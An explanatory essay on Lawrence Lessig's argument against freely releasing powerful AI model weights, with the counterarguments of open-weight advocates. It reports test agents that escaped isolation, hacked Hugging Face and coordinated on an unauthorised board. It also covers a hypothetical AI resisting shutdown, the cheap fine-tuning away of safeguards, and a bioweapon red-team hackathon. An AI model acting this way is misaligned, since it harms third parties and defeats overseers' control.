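# Lawrence Lessig's 2024 case against freely releasing powerful AI models

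## Lessig's record on open source and what releasing a model's weights means

Lawrence Lessig is an American legal scholar at Harvard Law School and the founder of Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes free copyright licences for people who want others to share and reuse their work. In 2024 he argued that the companies building the most capable AI models should not let just anyone download the models' weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Lessig made this case in an interview with the newsletter Transformer, in a column for The Economist, and in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols from developers of the most expensive models. His argument was of interest partly because he was himself a supporter of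 open source. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* counted him among the open-source community's "most prominent advocates".

### Creative Commons, *Free Culture* and two board seats

Copyright applies to a work automatically and reserves most uses for its owner. Creative Commons, which Lessig founded in 2001, offers standard licences that state which rights an author keeps and which they waive, so others can copy or adapt the work on those terms without negotiating. In a post excerpted on Creative Commons' *Lawrence Lessig* page, Lessig called the licences "a gaggle of legal hacks". He was also lead counsel in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, which challenged a 1998 statute that lengthened copyright terms. He lost the case in the Supreme Court in 2003.

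In *Free Culture* (2004), Lessig argued that American copyright had grown in almost every direction since 1974. The term had risen from 32 years to 95, the law had once mainly bound publishers but now bound practically everyone, and media ownership had become more concentrated. He put the book online under a Creative Commons licence on 25 March 2004. Three days later the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may study, change and pass on, elected him to its board (FSF 2004). It had already given him its annual award. He also sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Internet Society's *Lawrence Lessig*, a biography from his years as director of Harvard's ethics centre, already lists both seats as past, so he spoke for neither organisation in 2024.

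Holding all these posts doesn't imply a settled view about AI models. Lessig's most directly relevant work is older and concerns power more than sharing.

### Why Lessig thought open code limits governments

Lessig published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* in 1999 and a second edition, which volunteers helped him revise on a wiki, in 2006. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, argued that whether governments can regulate life online depends on how people build the network. He was responding to a common belief of the mid-1990s that governments could not regulate it. Software and hardware determine what a user can do online much as a statute would. For example, they determine whether a site can track its visitors, whether an outsider can read a message, and who can copy a file. He summarized this as "code is law" and credited the writers William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg for the idea.

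A critic writing in Cato Unbound, a libertarian journal, illustrated this idea with a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down even if they would ignore a posted limit. The critic disliked Lessig's next step, which was to argue that government "should push the architecture of the Net to facilitate its regulation". So even at the height of his reputation as a champion of openness, Lessig did not oppose regulating technology.

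A government that accepts this picture can order the firms that write the code to change it, instead of policing users one by one. Lessig's examples were American laws that require telephone carriers to build networks the police can tap and televisions to contain a chip for blocking programmes. These orders work because a company within the state's reach will comply once disobeying would hurt it more than help it, and because its customers can do little except accept the result.

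Lessig argued that open code lets users undo changes that a government demands in software. He used the term for software whose workings a knowledgeable person can inspect, and his main example was open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. He retold a story from Peter Harter, a former lawyer for the browser company Netscape. In 1996 Netscape released a version of SSL, a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and the French government asked the company to alter it so that the state could read the traffic. Netscape could in principle have written a French version. But once the browser's code was open, anyone could replace the French module with one that kept the traffic private, and users had every reason to prefer the replacement. In WideOpenNews' *Code Is Law, An Interview With Lawrence Lessig*, he described users opting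 out of regulation "by pulling out the government module" and plugging in another.

In the 2006 edition, he concluded, "To the extent that code is open code, the power of government is constrained." In his essay *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig (1999) compared this constraint to the separation of powers in the American constitution.

Lessig limited the claim to "relative, not absolute, regulability". Severe enough penalties would still produce some obedience. A state could also recover control if most people carried digital certificates that identified them online, or if manufacturers burned code into hardware, where even an open program cannot be modified. He also doubted that developers would remove every control they could. He thought they would resist a backdoor for spies but were "less likely to disable virus protection or spam filters".

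He also did not want all code to be open. In the 1999 essay he wrote that cyberspace needs a mix of open and closed spaces, as the physical world does, and that "the only enemy is the extremes". In the book he said he did not want to disable government, because some values "can be achieved only if government intervenes". Given these limits, his 2024 position seems less of a reversal than Transformer's phrase "one-time advocate for openness" suggests.

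Some tension remains. In 2006 Lessig discussed "trusted computing", a scheme in which a computer runs only programs that an approved authority has certified. He reasoned that certifiers cannot easily tell what a program does, so they would hesitate to vouch for programs they did not trust, and open projects would suffer. Opponents of SB 1047 voiced a similar fear about open AI models in 2024.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

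Building and running a model such as Meta's Llama 3 involves training data, training code, weights and inference code. The training data is a very large body of text. The training code is the program that feeds this text to the model and, after each batch, slightly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model's guess at the next word comes closer to the word that follows. The weights are those numbers as they stand when training ends. The inference code is a much shorter program that loads the weights, runs a user's input through them and returns an output. As safeguards, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they may put filters around it to catch what the training misses.

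A developer can publish any of these parts without the others. Meta published Llama 3's weights and the code for running them, and kept back the training data. An outsider could not rebuild the model from scratch with what Meta released, but did not need to, since Meta had already done the expensive work of training it. Many researchers therefore avoid the phrase "open-source model", though Meta prefers "open source", and speak of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public.

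If each weight is stored in two bytes, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 16 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. The 405-billion-weight model that Meta released in July 2024 takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips. Most individuals cannot afford such a server, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, copy it, pass it on and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour through further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, but it can also teach a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A separate filter is even easier to avoid, because the person running the model can leave it out. Llama's licence forbids a list of harmful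 uses, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing it on a stranger's machine.

The developer gives up most of its control over the model. It does not see what people ask the model and has no account to suspend when someone misuses it. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The release is also irreversible for practical purposes. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month later and takes the file off its website, the copies already in circulation keep working.

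A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can log and screen those requests, block a user, tighten the safeguards for every customer at once, or retire the model. Some developers also let customers pay to fine-tune closed models, but the training runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can inspect the examples a customer submits.

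Developers of closed models may not use these powers well. In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to head off restrictions by the American government. The signatories wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is true, and it is a reason to want outside scrutiny of closed developers, but the developer of an open-weight model still has no way to recall the model.

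Lessig wrote his account of regulation long before anyone released open-weight models, but it also applies to them. A legislature can order the developer of a closed model to make it refuse certain requests, and customers have to accept those refusals. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model works only until someone downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing. Netscape's users could similarly replace the French module, which Lessig welcomed as a check on the state, but in 2024 he feared that removing a model's safeguards would endanger the public.

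The parallel is weakest where Lessig had trusted developers to be sensible. A community that maintains a browser may well remove a backdoor and keep the spam filter, and its choice matters because most users take whatever it produces. But one person with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards for private use, whatever other users prefer.

His discussion of music sharing fits AI models better. He argued that even if the record industry drove every file-sharing company out of business, volunteers would keep the networks running, because the protocols were open. By the same reasoning, a state that wants to control an open-weight model has to act before its release or control the chips and computers that run it. SB 1047 took the first approach. In the Transformer interview, one of the remedies Lessig mentioned was a kill switch built into chips, which recalls his remark about code burned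 into hardware. His Economist column took up whether weights otherwise resemble source code, which programmers can read.

### The sequence of events in 2024

Lessig was worried about AI before he said anything in public about weights. In a February 2024 conversation, transcribed by Battelle in *Why Can’t We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*, he cited researchers who put the chance of losing control of advanced AI, with human extinction as the result, at 20 to 40 per cent. Even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, he said, two per cent would still be "a sufficient reason to regulate aggressively". He also said that AI might solve energy problems and cancer, and that he did not want to give that up. In the same month, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April.

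Lessig's first direct part in the year's disputes involved OpenAI, a closed developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress there, resigned in April and refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, although refusing put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk. The news site Vox reported on these agreements in May. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo recalled in a podcast, quoted by Gazetteer SF, that Lessig "offered pro bono services" after the Vox story. Roose (2024), reporting for The New York Times, called Lessig the pro bono lawyer for Kokotajlo's group, as does *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a later case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Lessig had earlier represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook.

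On 4 June thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity;
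- to set up an anonymous channel through which employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lessig told Roose that existing law fell short because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous AI system may break no law. He called employees "an important line of safety defense". OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company already had an anonymous hotline and was proud of its safety record. About a week after the letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees and was considering "every legal option". *12 former OpenAI employees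 asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in April 2025 Lessig filed a motion for twelve former employees who wanted to support the case that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

The signatories took no position on open weights. They complained that AI companies know far more than the public about the dangers of their own systems and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Lessig gave his time as a lawyer to that complaint, so he was hardly arguing a month later that companies deserve trust because they keep their weights to themselves. SB 1047 combined his two concerns, since it also included whistleblower protections.

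The Transformer interview, in which Lessig compared an open-weight model to a bomb given away free, was out by 5 July, when Transformer listed it in its weekly digest. On 23 July Meta released Llama 3.1. Transformer reported that week that Meta called the 405-billion-weight version "the first frontier-level open source AI model" and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an accompanying essay on the benefits of open-source AI. Lessig's column appeared in The Economist on 29 July, according to the list of his work kept by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, The Nation published a piece defending the bill on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

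## The 2024 interview: open weights compared to a bomb

Transformer published its interview with Lessig in early July 2024, before Meta released Llama 3.1. Lessig accepted that the models then available were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but he thought later ones might, and he wanted people to worry about those before anyone released them.

### From a free bomb to a system that resists shutdown

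Lessig told the newsletter Transformer that an open-weight model is like "a bomb that you're making available for free", and that there may be no way to defuse it. The comparison only works if users can easily remove a model's safeguards, which the newsletter said they can. It also said that open-weight models had already contributed to fake nude images, child sexual abuse material, propaganda and scams, and that some researchers feared bioweapons and cyberattacks from later models. The published quotations from Lessig don't mention any particular weapon. He said people should be anxious about AI "especially when we don't really understand how it could be misused".

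Lessig also worried that computer scientists do not know how to control AI systems. Someone might deploy a system "with a directive to protect itself against anybody who's attempting to disable it", and regaining control could then be extremely hard. This danger differs from misuse, although a malicious person could combine the two by giving the directive on purpose. Keeping the weights closed helps more against misuse than against loss of control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can turn away a stranger who wants malware, but hosting the model doesn't give it a way to control one that resists being switched off.

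Lessig also granted that open models have value, saying that open-source projects are the only way people in the developing world will get access to AI. This is a large concession, because if companies stopped releasing their most capable weights, poorer countries would have to rely on weaker models or on whatever access foreign companies chose to sell them. His only answer was that better safety techniques might one day make release acceptable.

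Supporters of open models often argue that openness improves security, as it did for software, because more people can look for and fix flaws. Lessig called this "an obviously fallacious argument". He said the world did not try to prevent nuclear annihilation by giving every country nuclear bombs. He saw no contradiction between believing in GNU/Linux, a free, publicly maintained operating system, and thinking that some risks need different handling.

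### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The nuclear example shows that spreading a technology doesn't always make people safer, but it doesn't show that AI models are more like bombs than operating systems, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Weights are harder to contain than bombs in one respect. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and conspicuous. But anyone with enough disk space can copy a model at almost no cost and use each copy repeatedly.

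Releasing weights is also close to irreversible, though Elizabeth Seger, director of technology policy at the British think tank Demos, thought people overstated this. She discussed it in *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea that included Lessig's interview in its reading list. She pointed out that the main hosting sites can take a model down. Most people who wanted it for harassment or fake nudes would then struggle to find it, but a highly motivated group could still get a copy. Irreversibility therefore matters most for the rare, extreme harms that the comparison to a bomb suggests. Seger also expected weights to leak from closed developers, so withholding a model gives little protection against a hostile state unless the developer has good security.

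The comparison is weakest on usefulness. A nuclear weapon has almost no civilian use, while people use the same model file to translate, write software and study disease. A nuclear reactor is a closer match. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) used that comparison in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* to argue against releasing future models. They noted that open input could plausibly improve reactors, yet societies do not share access to them. Like Lessig, they came to this view as supporters of openness, and they wrote that they "profoundly regret these findings". Reactors are also easier to govern than models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up the bomb can have civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. A model's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same file, and no inspector can see what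 people do with it on their own machines.

In 2026, Lessig stressed a difference between AI and nuclear weapons when he spoke to Harvard Law School for an article about a course on AI and national security that he had created with his colleague Jack Goldsmith. With nuclear weapons, he said, people understood the threat, could identify who had them, and knew what it took to guard against an unintended launch. "With this technology, we don't know what the risks are," he said, adding that perhaps nobody can control them. He also thought nonproliferation might be harder for AI because private companies, as well as states, develop it.

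He meant this as a reason to worry more, but it also weakens his 2024 analogy. Governments restricted nuclear weapons after seeing what two bombs did to Japanese cities. Someone who says that the risks of AI are unknown can't also assume that they are as large as those of nuclear weapons. There is still a case for caution, because nobody can undo a release, so developers should understand a model better before releasing it.

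### Replies from advocates of open models

Hardly anyone seems to have responded directly to the interview. The blogger TheZvi quoted it in *AI #71* under the heading "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This" and agreed with Lessig. Advocates of open models have responded to the same argument from other people, or to the general case against open weights.

The Transformer article presents the opposing view by quoting Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that "the future has to be open source". After leaving Meta, he gave his reasons more fully in a 2026 speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). LeCun argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, all of which have biases. Most countries can't afford to build their own, he said, and if a handful of American and Chinese companies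 own them all, democracy and cultural diversity will suffer. He wants countries to jointly train an open model and then adapt it to their own needs. LeCun's main argument is the point Lessig concedes about the developing world.

LeCun thought people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes. He compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century, and called them "medieval obscurantism". That comparison assumes that a model mainly passes on knowledge. LeCun does describe language models as stores of facts that can invent things only in mathematics and coding. But hacking depends on coding, and a model, unlike a book, can carry out an attack.

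In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, accepted a version of this point. He granted that a research paper describes a capability, while software "itself is the capability". He still thought restrictions were the wrong conclusion, arguing that published science could also help people do harm and "we don't respond by classifying physics". He added that closed models leak, users trick them into ignoring their safeguards, and a few firms decide what everyone else may build. But governments do classify the part of physics that explains how to build nuclear weapons. Lessig similarly wanted to keep most things open and treat the most dangerous ones differently.

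Siegel's historical argument is stronger. People once believed that secrecy kept software safe, but they were wrong, because developers around the world could find and fix problems in open code. It's less clear that this applies to open-weight models, even by his own account. He complained that their developers withhold the training code and data, and called the weights "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain".

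Seger also argued that programmers can often patch a software bug quickly, but no volunteer is going to write a patch that makes AI systems pursue the right goals. Someone who wants to misuse a model also has no reason to install an update that adds a safety filter. She agreed that researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but a developer could give them to vetted researchers without publishing them.

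Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, questioned how much control closed developers have. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned Congress three years earlier that nobody can monitor a released model or revoke access to it. Krikorian replied that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". They can choose from two million open models on Hugging Face, a hosting site, and most of the companies that release the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach.

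This is a good point about models that are already public, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should release one that is more dangerous than anything available. Until someone releases such a model, a criminal who wants it has to get access as the developer's customer or steal it.

### What a release adds to existing dangers

The "honest question" for Siegel was whether open models add meaningful risk to what is already available. Researchers call this marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow.

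In Tech Brew's October 2024 interview *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a paper on the subject in the journal Science, compared the evidence for several harms from open models. The evidence was strongest for sexual abuse imagery. The volume of child abuse material online had risen about tenfold in a year or so, much of the generated material came from open models such as Stable Diffusion, and police could not tell which images showed real children who needed rescuing. Voice-cloning scams were an intermediate case. For bioweapons, studies by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and the UK's AI Safety Institute had generally found that models gave no statistically significant advantage over tools such as a search engine.

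The US Commerce Department published an assessment on 30 July 2024, a few weeks after Lessig's interview. As quoted in R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, the assessment found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that point, and too little evidence to rule out future restrictions. The best-documented harm was one Lessig had not raised in his quoted remarks, and it builds up image by image, unlike the sudden catastrophe that a bomb suggests.

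Two experiments in biology show how hard it is to measure marginal risk. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, for a hackathon at MIT. The researchers asked participants to pose as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus and to be open about their intentions. Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one that other developers had fine-tuned to remove them, and could also search the web.

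The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained a complete plan in the one to three hours they had, though one person came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, while the computing power to train the original model would have cost an individual an estimated $3 million to $6 million.

The hackathon supports the claim that safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. It can't measure marginal risk, because it had no control group that worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that models make information easier to find and understand even when it is available elsewhere. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

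Hong and colleagues ran such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to either a control group that relied on the internet or a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a form of genetic engineering. The models were closed, but they ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so participants got roughly the same help as they would from an open-weight model of the same ability.

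Access to the models did not significantly affect whether people completed a core set of the tasks. This is much better evidence than the hackathon, and it counts against the fear that models from mid-2025 could turn novices into capable virologists. However, a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, people with some training might benefit more than novices, and models have improved a lot since.

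### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models were running as agents, able to take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. They got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find solutions to the exercises.

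About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to a review by the research institute METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

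This was the kind of loss of control that Lessig had feared, although nobody had told the agents to protect themselves and they were only trying to pass a test. But the models' weights were not public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the attack to a research model that the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model already available to the public, played a smaller part.

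MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, pointed out that this and similar incidents that summer happened during research and testing. A rule about releasing weights would not have prevented them. Still, OpenAI was able to quarantine the research model's weights afterwards, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do after release. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

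The intrusion also showed that open weights have a defensive use, which bombs lack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff first tried to analyse records of the attack with closed models, which blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. They could also run the model on their own machines, so the stolen credentials in the records stayed there.

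Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). Lessig's nuclear comparison doesn't account for this defensive use, since nobody can use a bomb to repair the damage done by another. But defenders can have access without everyone having it. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. GLM-5.2, by contrast, is as easy for attackers to download as it is for defenders.

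### The remedies Lessig asked for

Lessig named three things that might make him worry less: kill switches built into chips, safeguards that people cannot remove from open-weight models, and better ways to control AI. "We don't have any of those things right now," he said in 2024. By late 2026 there was still no sign that any of them had been fully achieved.

In 2024 Seger described chips that would refuse to run a model that lacked certain safety restrictions as promising but not yet available. Two years later Krikorian wrote that there was "no single kill switch to throw". Even if manufacturers built such switches into new chips, people could keep running open models on the computers they already own. The shutdown rule in SB 1047 would have applied to developers and would not have solved this problem.

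Seger mentioned a durable safeguard in which weights would stop working if someone altered them too much. That would also prevent harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons to release weights. Another idea is to leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, but someone might be able to add it back through fine-tuning. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that anyone could still download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to "hack all day long".

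Better control of AI models was also some way off. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter control over access to weights, and more computing power for monitoring the reasoning models write out as they work. It also said it would pace the development of new capabilities where necessary. MacCarthy and Beier wrote in October 2026 that alignment, or getting a model to act as its developers intend, was unsolved even for simple AI programs. They thought a sufficiently powerful model might escape even the best test environment anyone could devise.

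Alexander agreed that open weights were dangerous and probably unsustainable in the long run, but he did not want to campaign for a ban in advance. He expected AI to make terrorist attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and thought governments would step in after the first deaths. He also expected some warning from closed models, which were about six months ahead of open ones. He acknowledged that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

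A ban after the first attack would also come too late for the models already released. Waiting is therefore safe only if those models can do enough harm to alarm a government but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

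## The Economist column: why model weights differ from software code

On 29 July 2024 Lessig returned to the subject in The Economist, comparing AI models with software. *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, the Berkman Klein Center's short notice about the column, summarized his view that people who extend open-source principles to AI models may be oversimplifying the similarity between models and software. Lessig granted that people might learn from a model's weights, but he wanted them to weigh that benefit against the risk of someone misusing a highly capable model. "At some point," he wrote, "that risk is clearly too great."

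### Which parts of a model Lessig would share

Pedro (2024), a blogger who had read the column, gave a more detailed account in *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*. Pedro understood Lessig to split a model into source code, training data, inference code and weights. Developers would share the code and data without constraint, so that people could learn from them and build on them, but would significantly restrict the weights. The centre's notice doesn't mention this split, so the evidence for it is one reader's summary. The split fits the passage the centre quoted, where Lessig sees the benefit of weights as what people can learn from them.

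If Pedro read him correctly, Lessig wanted roughly the reverse of what Meta does with Llama. The French company Mistral likewise released the weights of its model Mistral 7B but said competition prevented it from sharing details of the data, according to *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, Wisconsin Law Review, 2026). Companies also have a legal reason to keep training data secret. Authors have sued OpenAI for training on copyrighted work, and a public dataset makes such lawsuits easier to bring.

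Open data can do harm too. Nobel and colleagues point out that a training set may contain health records or intimate photographs, and that an investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Because the dataset was open, the investigators could find this material, but so could anyone else.

Another problem is that anyone with the training data, the training code and enough computing power could produce similar weights. In the Astral Codex Ten post on open weights, Scott Alexander recalled objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he thought that anyone who got hold of its algorithms could become a leading AI lab. He found it less frightening for people to have a model they could use but not improve on. Publishing the data and code while withholding the weights would create the risk that worried him more. A lone criminal couldn't afford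 to train the model, but a government with enough chips could train its own and then build a better one.

### What people can learn from code, data and weights

Nobel and colleagues, an engineer and two law professors, think the debate has inherited from software the mistaken idea that AI is either open or closed. They divide an AI system into eight components, including data, code, weights, computing power, usage records and the instructions a company adds to each user's request. A developer can open each component to a different degree. Nobel and colleagues see openness as a means to other ends, so its value depends on which component a developer opens and for what purpose.

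The source code of ordinary software contains nearly everything that determines what the program does. A programmer can find the line that causes a fault and propose a fix on a site such as GitHub, and the maintainers can include it in the next version. A model's source code is much less informative, because a reader can't tell from the inference code or the training code what the finished model will do. Nobel and colleagues compare the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to its furniture, which determines how people use the rooms.

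Training data can explain some failures that code cannot. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Outside researchers with access to the data could check whether it included enough night scenes, dark-skinned pedestrians and wheelchair users. Many people could do this check, but few could fix the fault, because a proper fix may require retraining the model.

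Of a model's parts, the weights determine its behaviour most directly and are the hardest to read. No single number corresponds to a rule about wheelchairs. Researchers who have the weights can study the calculations inside the model, which they usually can't do with a closed one, and can change its behaviour by adjusting the numbers. But they can't retrain the underlying model to produce new weights without the training data, as Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, noted of Llama 3.2.

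This supports Lessig's main point. Open-source software became more secure because strangers could read it and fix it for everyone, which is harder to do with weights. Nobel and colleagues also consider releasing weights the most acute safety risk of openness, because nobody can undo a release.

But they don't conclude that governments should ban such releases. They complain that policymakers focus almost entirely on weights and treat openness as all or nothing, which makes prohibition seem a natural option. In the past, governments tried to restrict narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption and programs that unlock DVDs, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as a whole.

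### The case from the history of software

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued the opposite six days before Lessig's column, in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. Big technology companies had each built a closed version of Unix, but open-source Linux overtook them because developers everywhere could modify it. Fortune (2025) quoted his claim that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would spread the benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought large institutions with more computing power could use open models to hold off smaller attackers.

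The history of Linux gives good reason to expect open models to be popular and cheap. It has little bearing on misuse, since an operating system doesn't help an untrained person attack anyone. Zuckerberg himself became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nobel and colleagues note. He and Lessig then agreed that a developer should hold some models back, and the remaining question was which ones.

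Two years after his essay, industry made the same appeal to history in an open letter that 235 companies eventually signed. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the programmers who challenged closed software in the 1980s and whose successors' work now supports most of the internet. The signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or a small firm use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, depending on one supplier or handing over its data. They wanted the government to pay for shared datasets and computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

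They also admitted that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open-source software had shown "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "an open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", attacked that comparison. Its writer, Wang Zhiyuan, argued that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, so the letter in effect replaces "readable, therefore safe" with "testable, therefore safe". The criticism is fair, because a test can find only the faults that someone thought to look for. Testing is still valuable, and outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer's permission.

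Kelkar (2026) argued in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. If so, open weights may do more for the companies that build on them than for the public.

### Who signed the letter, and why Anthropic did not

Twenty-five organisations signed on the first day, 24 July 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google joined within days, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, and Amazon and Intel had joined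 by August.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Alexander quoted the company as supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", a statement he called ambiguous. That condition is probably why it didn't sign, because the letter makes no exception for dangerous models and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Anthropic's position is close to Lessig's. It may restrict open models heavily in practice, since Alexander reported that the industry expected them to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

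Masnick was scathing about it, pointing out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. His headline accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic also had a commercial dispute with open-weight developers. It had told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba was copying its models' abilities by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The letter defended distillation as a normal technique, but excluded unlawful copying from that defense.

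The signatories had their own financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund start-ups that want cheap models. These motives are a reason to discount both sides' claims to be acting for the public, but they don't show which side is right about the danger.

### Lambert and Xu's case against a ban

A month before the letter, Lambert and Xu (2026) had made the argument from software more bluntly in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. After describing what open source had done for education, innovation and competition, they asked whether AI changed any of this and answered "No". They credited open source with more than $8 trillion of economic benefits. They described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that was already concentrating power, and open-weight models as the only counterweight for start-ups, universities and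 businesses that want an alternative.

On safety, they repeated the programmers' saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and gave two examples of what engineers can do with open models. The first was fixing bugs in the software that runs a model, which is ordinary source code that Lessig did not want to restrict. The second was tuning out unwanted behaviour, such as the censorship in some Chinese models. This is a real benefit of having the weights, but people use the same method to remove a model's refusal to help with an attack.

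Lambert and Xu conceded that the security implications of open models with frontier capabilities were "worth monitoring", so their position is less absolute than their "No" suggests. It closely resembles the advice the American government received in 2024.

### When the risk becomes too great

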